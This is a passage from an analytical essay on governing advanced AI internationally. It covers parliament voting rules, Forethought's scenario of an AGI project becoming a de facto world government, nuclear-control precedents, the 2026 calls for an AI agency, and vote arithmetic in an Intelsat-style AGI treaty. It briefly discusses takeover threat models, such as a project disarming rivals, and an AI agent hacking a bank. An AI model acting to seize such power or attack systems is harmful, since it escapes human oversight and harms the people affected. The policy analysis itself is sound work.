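If A's members always voted together, A would win every vote under one person, one vote, and the other four countries would have no power. But if 40% of A's members broke with the rest and supported the licence, it would pass with 64% of the vote.

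Much therefore depends on whether members are free to disagree with their governments. The UNPA Campaign suggests secret ballots, seating by political group and a ban on governments recalling members early. It would let countries without free elections send members of their national parliaments, including the opposition. These measures don't help much if the national parliament has no real opposition, as in China. Secret ballots would also hide members' votes from the citizens who are supposed to hold them to account.

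### When an AI project becomes the government

The discussion so far has assumed that people would set up a world government on purpose. *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how one might arise without anybody planning it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note and calls it unfinished work with weakly held conclusions.

The argument concerns the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. If developers can make such a system reliably follow instructions, someone has to choose those instructions. By default, the project's governing board would write the model specification and settle disputes about it. AGI might then rapidly improve AI research and produce superintelligence. With a large enough lead, the project could automate most of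 the economy, disarm its rivals and prevent anyone else from building a competing system, and it could choose whether to give that power back. The board would then effectively be a world government, and its voting rules would serve as its constitution.

Every step in this scenario is uncertain. Forethought says that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be, and that other countries might intervene in time. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over first. Forethought thinks the scenario, if possible, is a reason to prefer a project led by several democratic governments, with fixed and unequal votes, under a temporary arrangement. It does not claim these features are best overall.

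Several governments should be safer than one because an authoritarian leader could not take control alone. As an illustration, Forethought supposes that any democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance that all four would be willing is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. But the number who must conspire depends on the voting rules.

Forethought lists eight likely members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. If votes were proportional to population, the United States would have about 46%. An authoritarian American president would then need only one ally from Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea or Canada to reach a majority, or both Australia and the Netherlands. Under Forethought's assumptions, there is about a 14% chance that authoritarian leaders would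 hold a majority of the votes. If decisions required two-thirds of the votes, the chance that they would hold enough would fall to about 3%. The real risk could be higher, because a war or an economic crisis might push several countries towards authoritarian leaders at the same time.

### Why only democracies?

Forethought gives three reasons for leaving most of the world out. The first is that the United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy, so pushing for one might result in the US building AGI alone. The American survey result and the US government's rejection of global AI governance support this.

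The second is that including everyone would add little. Forethought wants a diversity of moral views among those in charge. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people increases the number represented by eight factors of ten. Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. But by this measure, taking the vote away from nine-tenths of a country's citizens would also reduce the number represented by only one factor of ten, and few people would call that a small loss. The people left out may also have different needs and beliefs from those included, which is the kind of diversity Forethought is trying to preserve.

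Finally, Forethought fears that a global electorate would be more willing to accept a dictator. It says that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the eight likely coalition members. Both numbers appear to come from a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. But Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives 31% as the median for all 24 countries and does not mention 64%.

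Forethought may have weighted each country by population. India has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' people, and 85% of Indians supported at least one of the two systems. If the figures were weighted, India would contribute about 35 of the 64 percentage points. Weighting would describe a worldwide electorate fairly, but it would also make the result depend heavily on one country.

It is also unclear how much the answers reveal about what people would vote for, because respondents could approve of several systems at once. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports median approval of 77% for representative democracy and 26% for a strong leader unchecked by parliament or the courts. When Pew asked people in their own words how to improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. But at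 least a quarter of people in the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea liked the idea of a strong leader, so a coalition of democracies would have the problem too.

### Fixed votes and a temporary constitution

Forethought rejects one country, one vote partly because, it says, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. By the UN's figures, only 63 member states are small enough for that, with fewer than about 3.5 million people each. Counting dependent territories such as Bermuda and Greenland brings the total to roughly 100, but these have no vote at the UN. One hundred member states would each have at least 35 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought's point still holds, since a 35-fold difference is very far from political equality.

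The votes would be fixed because, after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, for example by creating digital people. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take over. Fixed votes remove the incentive to grow for this reason, but Forethought admits that they could become badly out of proportion to population. Ordinary demographic change would be enough to cause this. The UN projects that South Korea's population will fall by more than half by 2100 while the American population grows, so under fixed votes a South Korean would have nearly three times as much voting power as an American.

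Partly for this reason, Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Members could then design something better with the help of AGI. The precedent is the satellite organisation Intelsat, whose interim agreement of 1964 set a timetable for negotiating a permanent one but stayed in force until its members had replaced it. However, someone would have to enforce the deadline. If the project had an overwhelming advantage by then, the members who benefited from the old rules could refuse to change them, and no outside power could make them. The founding agreement could end the board's authority if talks fail, which would give every member a reason to compromise but could also leave nobody in charge of a superintelligence.

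### What the people outside are owed

The eight countries on Forethought's list have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought would have the coalition offer everyone else large benefits from AGI and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Forethought remains reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

Even if the coalition kept its word, it would be making decisions for billions of people who had no part in them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal criticise the habit of judging AI governance only by its results. They argue that how people make the decisions also matters in itself, and that a body needs at least a minimum of democracy to have the right to rule. Forethought's main arguments for a coalition are about feasibility and results,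 so they don't answer this objection.

Erman and Furendal agree with Forethought that companies cannot make AI governance democratic. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they argue that companies lack the kind of authority this requires, though they accept that companies may improve transparency and accountability.

Erman and Furendal (2025) conclude in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. They add that who should have a say, and over what, depends on why one values democracy. Someone who values it mainly as protection against tyranny could accept a coalition of democracies if that turned out to be the safest option. The same coalition would be acceptable only as an emergency measure to someone who thinks people are owed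 an equal part in decisions that govern their lives.

That second view requires something firmer than a promise of benefits, which the coalition could later withdraw, but it does not require an 800-seat parliament with power over every model. Non-members could, for example, have a vote on any change to the parts of the model specification that protect them. If the AI systems reliably followed the specification, they would refuse an order to violate those protections until the non-members had agreed. Non-members would still need a way to check that the coalition had not secretly trained a system without that rule.

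## The nuclear precedent and the 2026 call for an AI agency

Governments first tried to build such a check for the atomic bomb. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority that would stop anyone from making bombs in secret and would eventually cover the American programme too. The plan failed, but a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), later took on part of the job. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have the IAEA in mind as the model for AI.

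### International ownership

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. One of the five, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory and taught the others the physics.

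The consultants rejected a treaty under which each country would run its own nuclear plants and admit inspectors. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at the owner's intentions. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would spend their careers policing other people's work, which meant the inspectors would know less than the people they inspected.

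The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed putting the dangerous work under international ownership instead. An authority would control uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium in quantity, and do the research on nuclear explosives. Countries could keep work that was hard to turn to weapons, such as producing isotopes for medicine. An inspector would not need to know why a government was running an enrichment plant, because any such plant outside the authority would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the ones on its soil would alert all the others before it had any bombs. The consultants relied on that warning and wrote little about punishment.

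The partnership of governments and companies that Belfield describes would apply the same idea to AI. If only the partnership could train models above a certain size, a private training run of that size would be a violation whatever its purpose. But the rule works only if the activities it permits are safe. The consultants counted "denatured" plutonium as safe because they thought it would be useless for weapons, which turned out to be too optimistic. Better algorithms could similarly make models below the training threshold dangerous, so an authority would need the power to move it.

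### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept international control but would accept management of the dangerous plants instead of ownership. He also added swift punishment for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto such a punishment, so a member that broke the agreement could block its own. Baruch therefore wanted them to give up the veto in these cases.

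Acheson thought the addition would ruin any chance of Soviet agreement without making anyone safer. In his view, the only real way to punish a great power was war, and a United Nations vote would not make a war easier to fight.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto. His government expected the United States to command a majority in any UN body, and it did in the Atomic Energy Commission, where Poland was the only Soviet ally among the twelve members. On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the main points of the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. If those ten delegates had been independent judges, each right 70% of the time, the odds that they were right would have been nearly 4,800 to 1. But most of them represented countries that depended on American money or protection, so the margin mainly measured American influence.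 The Commission could only report to the Security Council, where in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's work, a year before it tested an atomic bomb.

The voting rule was probably not the main reason for the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and it is hard to see what would have made him stop. The order of the steps also favoured the United States, which would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its programme. Gromyko proposed destroying all existing bombs first and introducing controls later, which Washington would not accept. A freeze on training new AI models would raise the same difficulty, because the country with the best model on the day of the freeze would keep its lead and all the others would have to agree not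 to catch up.

### How the IAEA decides

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency that would spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that recipients did not use it for weapons. The IAEA opened in 1957 on roughly those terms. Governments run their own plants and the agency inspects them, the arrangement Lilienthal's consultants had rejected.

The agency has about 180 member states. Each has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year, but a 35-seat Board of Governors holds most of the power. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members: the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in each region not represented among the ten. The Conference elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. In practice, the five permanent members of the Security Council always sit on the Board, but none has a veto there.

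| Decision | Who decides | Majority of those voting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a state has broken its inspection agreement, and reporting it to the Security Council | Board | Simple |
| Budget | Board, then Conference | Two-thirds |
| Appointing the Director General | Board, with the Conference's approval | Two-thirds in the Board |
| Suspending the rights of a persistent violator | Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two-thirds |
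| Amending the founding statute | Conference, followed by ratification | Two-thirds, and ratification by two-thirds of members |

This divides power cleverly between the elected and designated members. If all 35 members vote, 18 can find a state in violation, so the 22 elected members could do it against the wishes of all 13 designated ones. A budget needs 24 votes, so 12 members are enough to block it (a blocking minority), and the designated members could do that by themselves. An AI agency on this pattern would guarantee seats to the United States and China without giving either a veto. The other eight seats for the "most advanced" states would be awkward to fill, because the countries in line for them are far behind those two.

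The Director General runs the staff under the Board's control and cannot declare a state guilty. Inspectors measure nuclear material, take samples, and install seals and cameras at the sites that governments declare. Before 1991 they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, partly because they inspected only the sites Iraq had declared. The agency then drafted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared sites at short notice, but only in states that accept it. A government can also reject an individual inspector.

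The Board can report a violator to the Security Council, but only the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. This takes nine of its fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. Suppose a state has broken the rules, and each Council member independently has a 70% chance of recognising this and voting yes, and otherwise votes no. A simple majority of the fifteen would act 95% of the time, but with the vetoes, the Council would act only about 17% of the time. The true figure might be higher because real members can abstain, which does not count as a veto, or lower because a permanent member may protect an ally even when it recognises a violation.

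The IAEA also avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, while all other parties accepted inspection of their nuclear material. Those five are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The agency therefore has the most authority over states that never had the bomb. An agency for frontier AI would have to start with the United States and China, because the leading developers are there. The IAEA's record offers little evidence about whether inspectors can restrain the strongest states.

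### Iran and the limits of a technical finding

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated, and by November 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had reported that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. He also reported that there was so far no evidence of a link to a weapons programme, but that the agency needed more time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful. Inspectors could establish what nuclear material Iran had and whether Iran had declared it, but they could not determine what Iran intended to do with it.

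The Board deplored the concealment but made no formal finding of non-compliance, which would have sent the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral might have ended the talks. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium. The next month the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, largely because of failures that ElBaradei had described two years earlier. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, which imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation.

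By contrast, the Board made no such finding against South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000. Leniency was reasonable because the quantity was tiny and South Korea had reported it, but the country had broken the same kind of agreement as Iran. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's inspections department, wanted to limit such discretion. In *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006), he proposed that the Security Council agree in advance, without naming any country, on what would follow a finding of non-compliance. States might accept such a rule more easily when they don't know whether it will apply to a rival or a friend.

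The Council later found another way around the veto. When it lifted the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it provided that they would return 30 days after any party to the deal complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which normally protects the accused country, could therefore bring the sanctions back by blocking that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, though they deny that the step was lawful. An AI agency could do the same by granting licences that lapse unless its board renews them.

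### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The list published by Finland's president had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan. By late November the count had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

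The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out inspections, but the call's wording is more cautious. An institution that "enables" verification might only publish methods for others to use, and one that "convenes" states makes no decisions itself. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the signatories did not create an agency, specify any thresholds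 or make testing compulsory.

Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take it up because they are more focused. The choice of forum matters because the G7 leaves out China, while the G20 includes China and the United States but has no seat for Norway.

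None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first signatories. The IAEA's founders planned for a similar risk by requiring 18 states to ratify their statute before it took effect, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Under a similar rule, an AI agency would already have enough supporters, but it could not open without some of the states that host the leading developers.

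Critics of the call object to it for different reasons. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because nobody could control the spread of the technology. His objection is reasonable for finished models, since a file is much easier to hide than uranium ore or an enrichment plant. It is weaker for training, as long as Belfield's assumption about large data centres holds.

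Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports testing and incident reports but doubts that the world needs a central institution. The internet grew under many organisations with separate tasks, joined by common standards, and he would build expertise on AI in the same way, which would make governments less dependent on companies for evidence. But most operators follow internet standards without any inspector because a network that doesn't follow them has trouble connecting to the others. AI developers lack that incentive to run safety tests, since a model still works if its developer skips them.

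The campaigning group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told cash.ch that the EU and the US government could already act by enforcing existing laws, including those against computer intrusion. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asks every country to require licences and to shut non-compliant companies out of its market. These measures need no global vote, and a large market such as the EU could use them to put real pressure on a company. They would help small countries less, because most developers could leave those markets without losing much.

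*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) makes the best case for an agency from the point of view of such countries. Britain and the United States have public institutes that test frontier models by agreement with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should lack the same assurance. He also describes how, in mid-2026, the White House suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model and two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it, without other countries having a say in either decision.

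### Who spoke at the Security Council

Two days after the launch, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the members that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Amodei asked for an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons, and for common tests, better verification and international incident reporting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The other speakers from outside government were Bengio and Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face.

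An article in IPS Journal by a former OECD official criticised this choice of speakers. Bengio was the only one from outside both government and industry. Apart from the representatives of member countries, no speaker was a woman or came from the global South or civil society. The article suggests that the Council could have invited Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the UN panel. Altman and Amodei know things about frontier models that no diplomat does, but they also run companies that the proposed rules would bind. A council that hears mostly from them may learn a lot about losing control of AI but very little about what automation is doing to workers in Kenya, for example. Bengio at least disputed one of the industry's premises, telling members that the race between companies "is not a law of nature", as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports.

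### Washington and Beijing

The American government rejected the whole idea. The day before the meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted international bodies to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. In June nearly three dozen countries had signed an American-led declaration that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). About as many later backed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

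China's position is less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. ABC News reports that he also warned against cliques that force countries to take sides and against powers that seek "digital hegemony". He promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and run. A country that publishes its models can easily cooperate on incident reports, but it would have more trouble with an agency that decided who may hold a copy of a dangerous model.

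The US and Chinese governments have been willing to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

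This dialogue includes the two leading AI powers, whose participation the call lacks. Its voting rule is simple, since nothing happens unless both agree. The other 191 UN members have no vote and no right to see what the two tell each other. If an AI system attacked Chinese networks from American servers, a warning through the channel could prevent a war. The warning would help Barbados only if one of the two powers passed it on.

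### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados hosted the next attempt to include everyone else. At the end of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres and Mottley called on UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to HeadTopics, Gill had said beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, but would not be a treaty or regulation. Many countries need such a structure, since by Gill's figures high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. The hosts' closing declaration included no firm funding pledges, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

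Mottley made the more concrete demand that a country buying an AI system should have the right, as a condition of the purchase, to switch it off. She also thought a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A country could use its off-switch without the approval of a world majority, and other countries could keep using the system. But the switch would work only on systems the country had bought, and the agent that hacks the bank may be running somewhere else.

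In a video message, President Macron of France suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a country's market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the text. The IAEA's founders offered nuclear technology to countries that accepted inspection, and market access could provide some of the same incentive.

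### The missing rules

These texts leave out much that a constitution would need, including which states would belong to the institution and who would represent each one. For comparison, the article in IPS Journal cites the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from different countries set common standards. The committee works because its members do roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, so one government might send a diplomat while another sends a general or an official responsible for attracting data centres.

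There is no voting rule either. The same article points to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which technical staff assess each country and the members approve the assessment by consensus minus one. The country under review cannot block a finding against itself, which was Baruch's aim, but any two members together can. Under this rule, the Soviet Union and Poland could have stopped the American plan in 1946. The rule would work well against a state with no allies, but the United States and China each have allies, and either would need only one of them to block an unwelcome finding.

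The largest gap concerns who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If the developer decides, it has a motive to find that its model falls just short. The host government may have the same motive if it wants its companies to win. A board of states would be more independent, but the Iranian case suggests that it might wait until a declaration suited its members. The Director General could act within days, but would then hold a power that no IAEA chief has had.

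How much that power should worry governments depends on what a declaration triggers. If it only brings states together, as the signatories propose, the Director General could safely hold that power. Article 99 of the UN Charter already lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to the Security Council's attention without a vote. If a declaration also halted a release, the halt could take effect at once and end after 30 days unless the board voted to extend it. A false alarm would then delay the release by a month. If the board deadlocked, the halt would expire and the developer could release the model, so a reader more worried about catastrophe than delay would prefer a halt that lasted until the board voted to lift it.

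## Weighted votes in the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The IAEA's voting rules suit an agency that inspects nuclear plants that others own. Forethought has drafted rules for a more ambitious arrangement, in which several governments own the project that builds AGI. It borrowed the rules from Intelsat, the organisation that had built the first worldwide network of communications satellites by 1969.

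### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Intelsat began in August 1964 with a list of nineteen prospective members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and fifteen European states. Each would pay a fixed percentage of the costs, called its quota, and have one vote for each percentage point. The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Under the founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), the United States had 61 votes out of 100. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each.

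A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. For fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. The United States therefore needed 73.5 votes in total, including 12.5 from other members. The other members had 39 votes between them, so they could pass nothing without the United States.

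Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the Americans needed some European support to reach the margin of 12.5. If the committee had not agreed on certain urgent matters after sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5. Western Europe, voting together, could therefore delay a choice of satellite for two months but could not stop it. A valid meeting also needed 8.5 votes more than the largest member had, so the United States could not do even ordinary business alone.

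New members diluted everyone's quota, but the treaty capped their combined share at 17%, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6% (83% of 61%). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the original American share as 60.1%, which looks like a mistake, since the same dilution would have taken it below half. Forethought also notes that members made most decisions unanimously. This makes it hard to tell how much the Americans were restrained by the voting rule and how much by a wish to keep their partners happy.

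In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. The members hoped to have a permanent agreement in force by January 1970, but it took effect in February 1973. It reduced American power a good deal. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much of the network that governor's country used. The other governors shared any excess equally.

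The board could pass a substantive decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Suppose the board had twenty governors and the American one, with 40% of the votes, opposed a plan. The other nineteen would have only 60%, short of two-thirds, but any seventeen of them could still pass it. Blocking a decision therefore took at least four governors, and no country could pass or block one alone. An assembly above the board gave each state one vote on general policy and on amendments.

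According to Forethought, the United States agreed to give up so much because it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. Everyone also expected its technological lead to shrink, which would have weakened its bargaining position anyway. Forethought admits that AGI could widen the American lead instead, which would give the United States less reason to make the same trade.

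### Fifty-two per cent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the eight democracies on its list of likely coalition members, plus New Zealand. Five are the English-speaking countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, which Forethought defines as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. This definition is more demanding than the one most people use. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

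| Shareholder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Buyers, as the project sells shares in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it stays out of frontier training and does not attack members. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among these countries, and the other half in proportion to population. Companies and individuals could buy shares and collect profits but could not vote.

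Votes are proportional to equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, as majority shareholder, would make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Such decisions cover the fundamental parts of the model specification, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

Forethought's list of major decisions omits some very important choices, even in the longer version that accompanies its draft treaty. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the project could move that threshold, but neither power is on the list. Unless the project's safety policy prevented it, the United States could use its 52% to approve a huge training run by an American company outside the project. It could also decide alone when the project should start its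 next run and whether to pause one. That last power is surprising, because Forethought wants a monopoly on AGI largely so that the developer can slow down when it needs to.

### When two-thirds is one country

If other states bought all 23% of the equity on sale, and every share held by a state carried votes, the United States would have 52% of the votes. The nine founders together would have 67%, just over two-thirds. To reach two-thirds, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points from other states. Without support from non-founders, it would need nearly every other founder.

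If companies bought the 23% instead, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority without a partner. It would have that majority as long as companies held at least 22 of the 23 percentage points, because its 52% is two-thirds of 78%.

That sounds unlikely, but the same arithmetic applies on the first day, because the project sells the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes. The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself until other states had bought more than one percentage point.

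| Which equity carries votes | Total | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and states that have bought all 23% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Founders and states that have bought all 23% | 90% | 57.8% |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% |

In all four cases, requiring six founders to agree would prevent the United States from acting alone. Forethought includes this requirement in the main proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty, where a major decision needs only two-thirds of the votes. The footnotes don't include it either. The omission is probably an oversight, since Forethought presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same plan, but a government that signed the draft would be bound by its text.

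Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could remove any protection for the other members. For example, it could delete the constraint that Forethought wants in the model specification to prevent an AI system from being loyal to a single country or person. It could also delete the deadline for replacing the temporary arrangement, which is five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

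Strong sales to other states would not fully solve the problem. If one rich ally bought 15 of the 23 percentage points, that ally and the United States would have 67% of the vote and could change the treaty even if the other eight founders voted against the change.

Intelsat's original rule would have avoided this. Its threshold was the largest member's share plus a fixed margin, so it rose whenever that member's share rose. If the largest member had held 67.5% of the vote, the threshold would have been 80%. A fixed two-thirds threshold gives less protection than the Intelsat rule as soon as the voting shares change, even though it looks stricter.

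### Voting weight and voting power

The 15% held by the other founders may give them a great deal of power or none, depending on the voting rule. The Banzhaf index, a measure of this power, is calculated by counting, for each member, the combinations of yes and no votes by the others in which that member's vote decides the result. A member's index is its count divided by the total of all members' counts.

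With 52% of the votes under a simple majority rule, the United States decides every outcome alone, and no other member's vote can change the result. The same is true of major decisions under the draft treaty before any shares are sold, because the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself.

If the rule that six founders must agree is restored, the American vote decides the outcome whenever at least five of the other eight founders approve. That happens in 93 of the 256 ways those eight can vote. Each of the other founders decides the outcome only when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven approve, which happens in 35 cases. The total number of deciding votes is therefore 93 + 8 × 35, or 373.

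| Major decisions before any shares are sold | United States | Other eight founders | Countries in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes, if free shares carry them | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Power under the draft treaty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Power if six founders must agree | 25% | 75% | 0% |

Three-quarters of the power over major decisions depends on one clause that the proposal leaves out. With or without it, the countries in good standing have no power over these decisions, because their votes never change a result.

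The figure of 75% somewhat overstates the power of the eight. The United States would still be more than twice as likely as any one of them to decide a vote, and nothing could pass without it. Like the square-root rule, the index assumes independent votes, although some of the founders are close allies. If the Five Eyes countries always voted together, they would be one founder short of the six needed and would have to persuade the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those four could block a major decision by voting together.

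At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, members' votes depend mainly on their financial contributions. Changing those contributions requires 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% can block a change. The United States had 16.52%, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019), so it had a veto with less than a third of the voting share that Forethought would give it.

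They have used this power, sometimes without quite meaning to. In 2010 the IMF agreed on reforms to its board and its members' contributions. Three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, had to accept the board reform. In April 2015, the Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that most members had approved the package but that it still needed American approval, which required a law from Congress. By January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the board reform, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. A government's formal veto may therefore be controlled in practice by its legislature, and an AGI project might not be able to wait five years for Congress to act.

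A high threshold also gives small members a larger share of voting power, but this can be misleading. Australia has 1.33% of IMF votes. Figures in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) put its Banzhaf index at 1.23% when a decision needs half the votes and 1.92% when it needs 85%. As the threshold approaches unanimity, almost any member's refusal can matter, so power becomes more equal. But far fewer proposals can pass, so although Australia's share of power is larger, the members' overall ability to act is much smaller.

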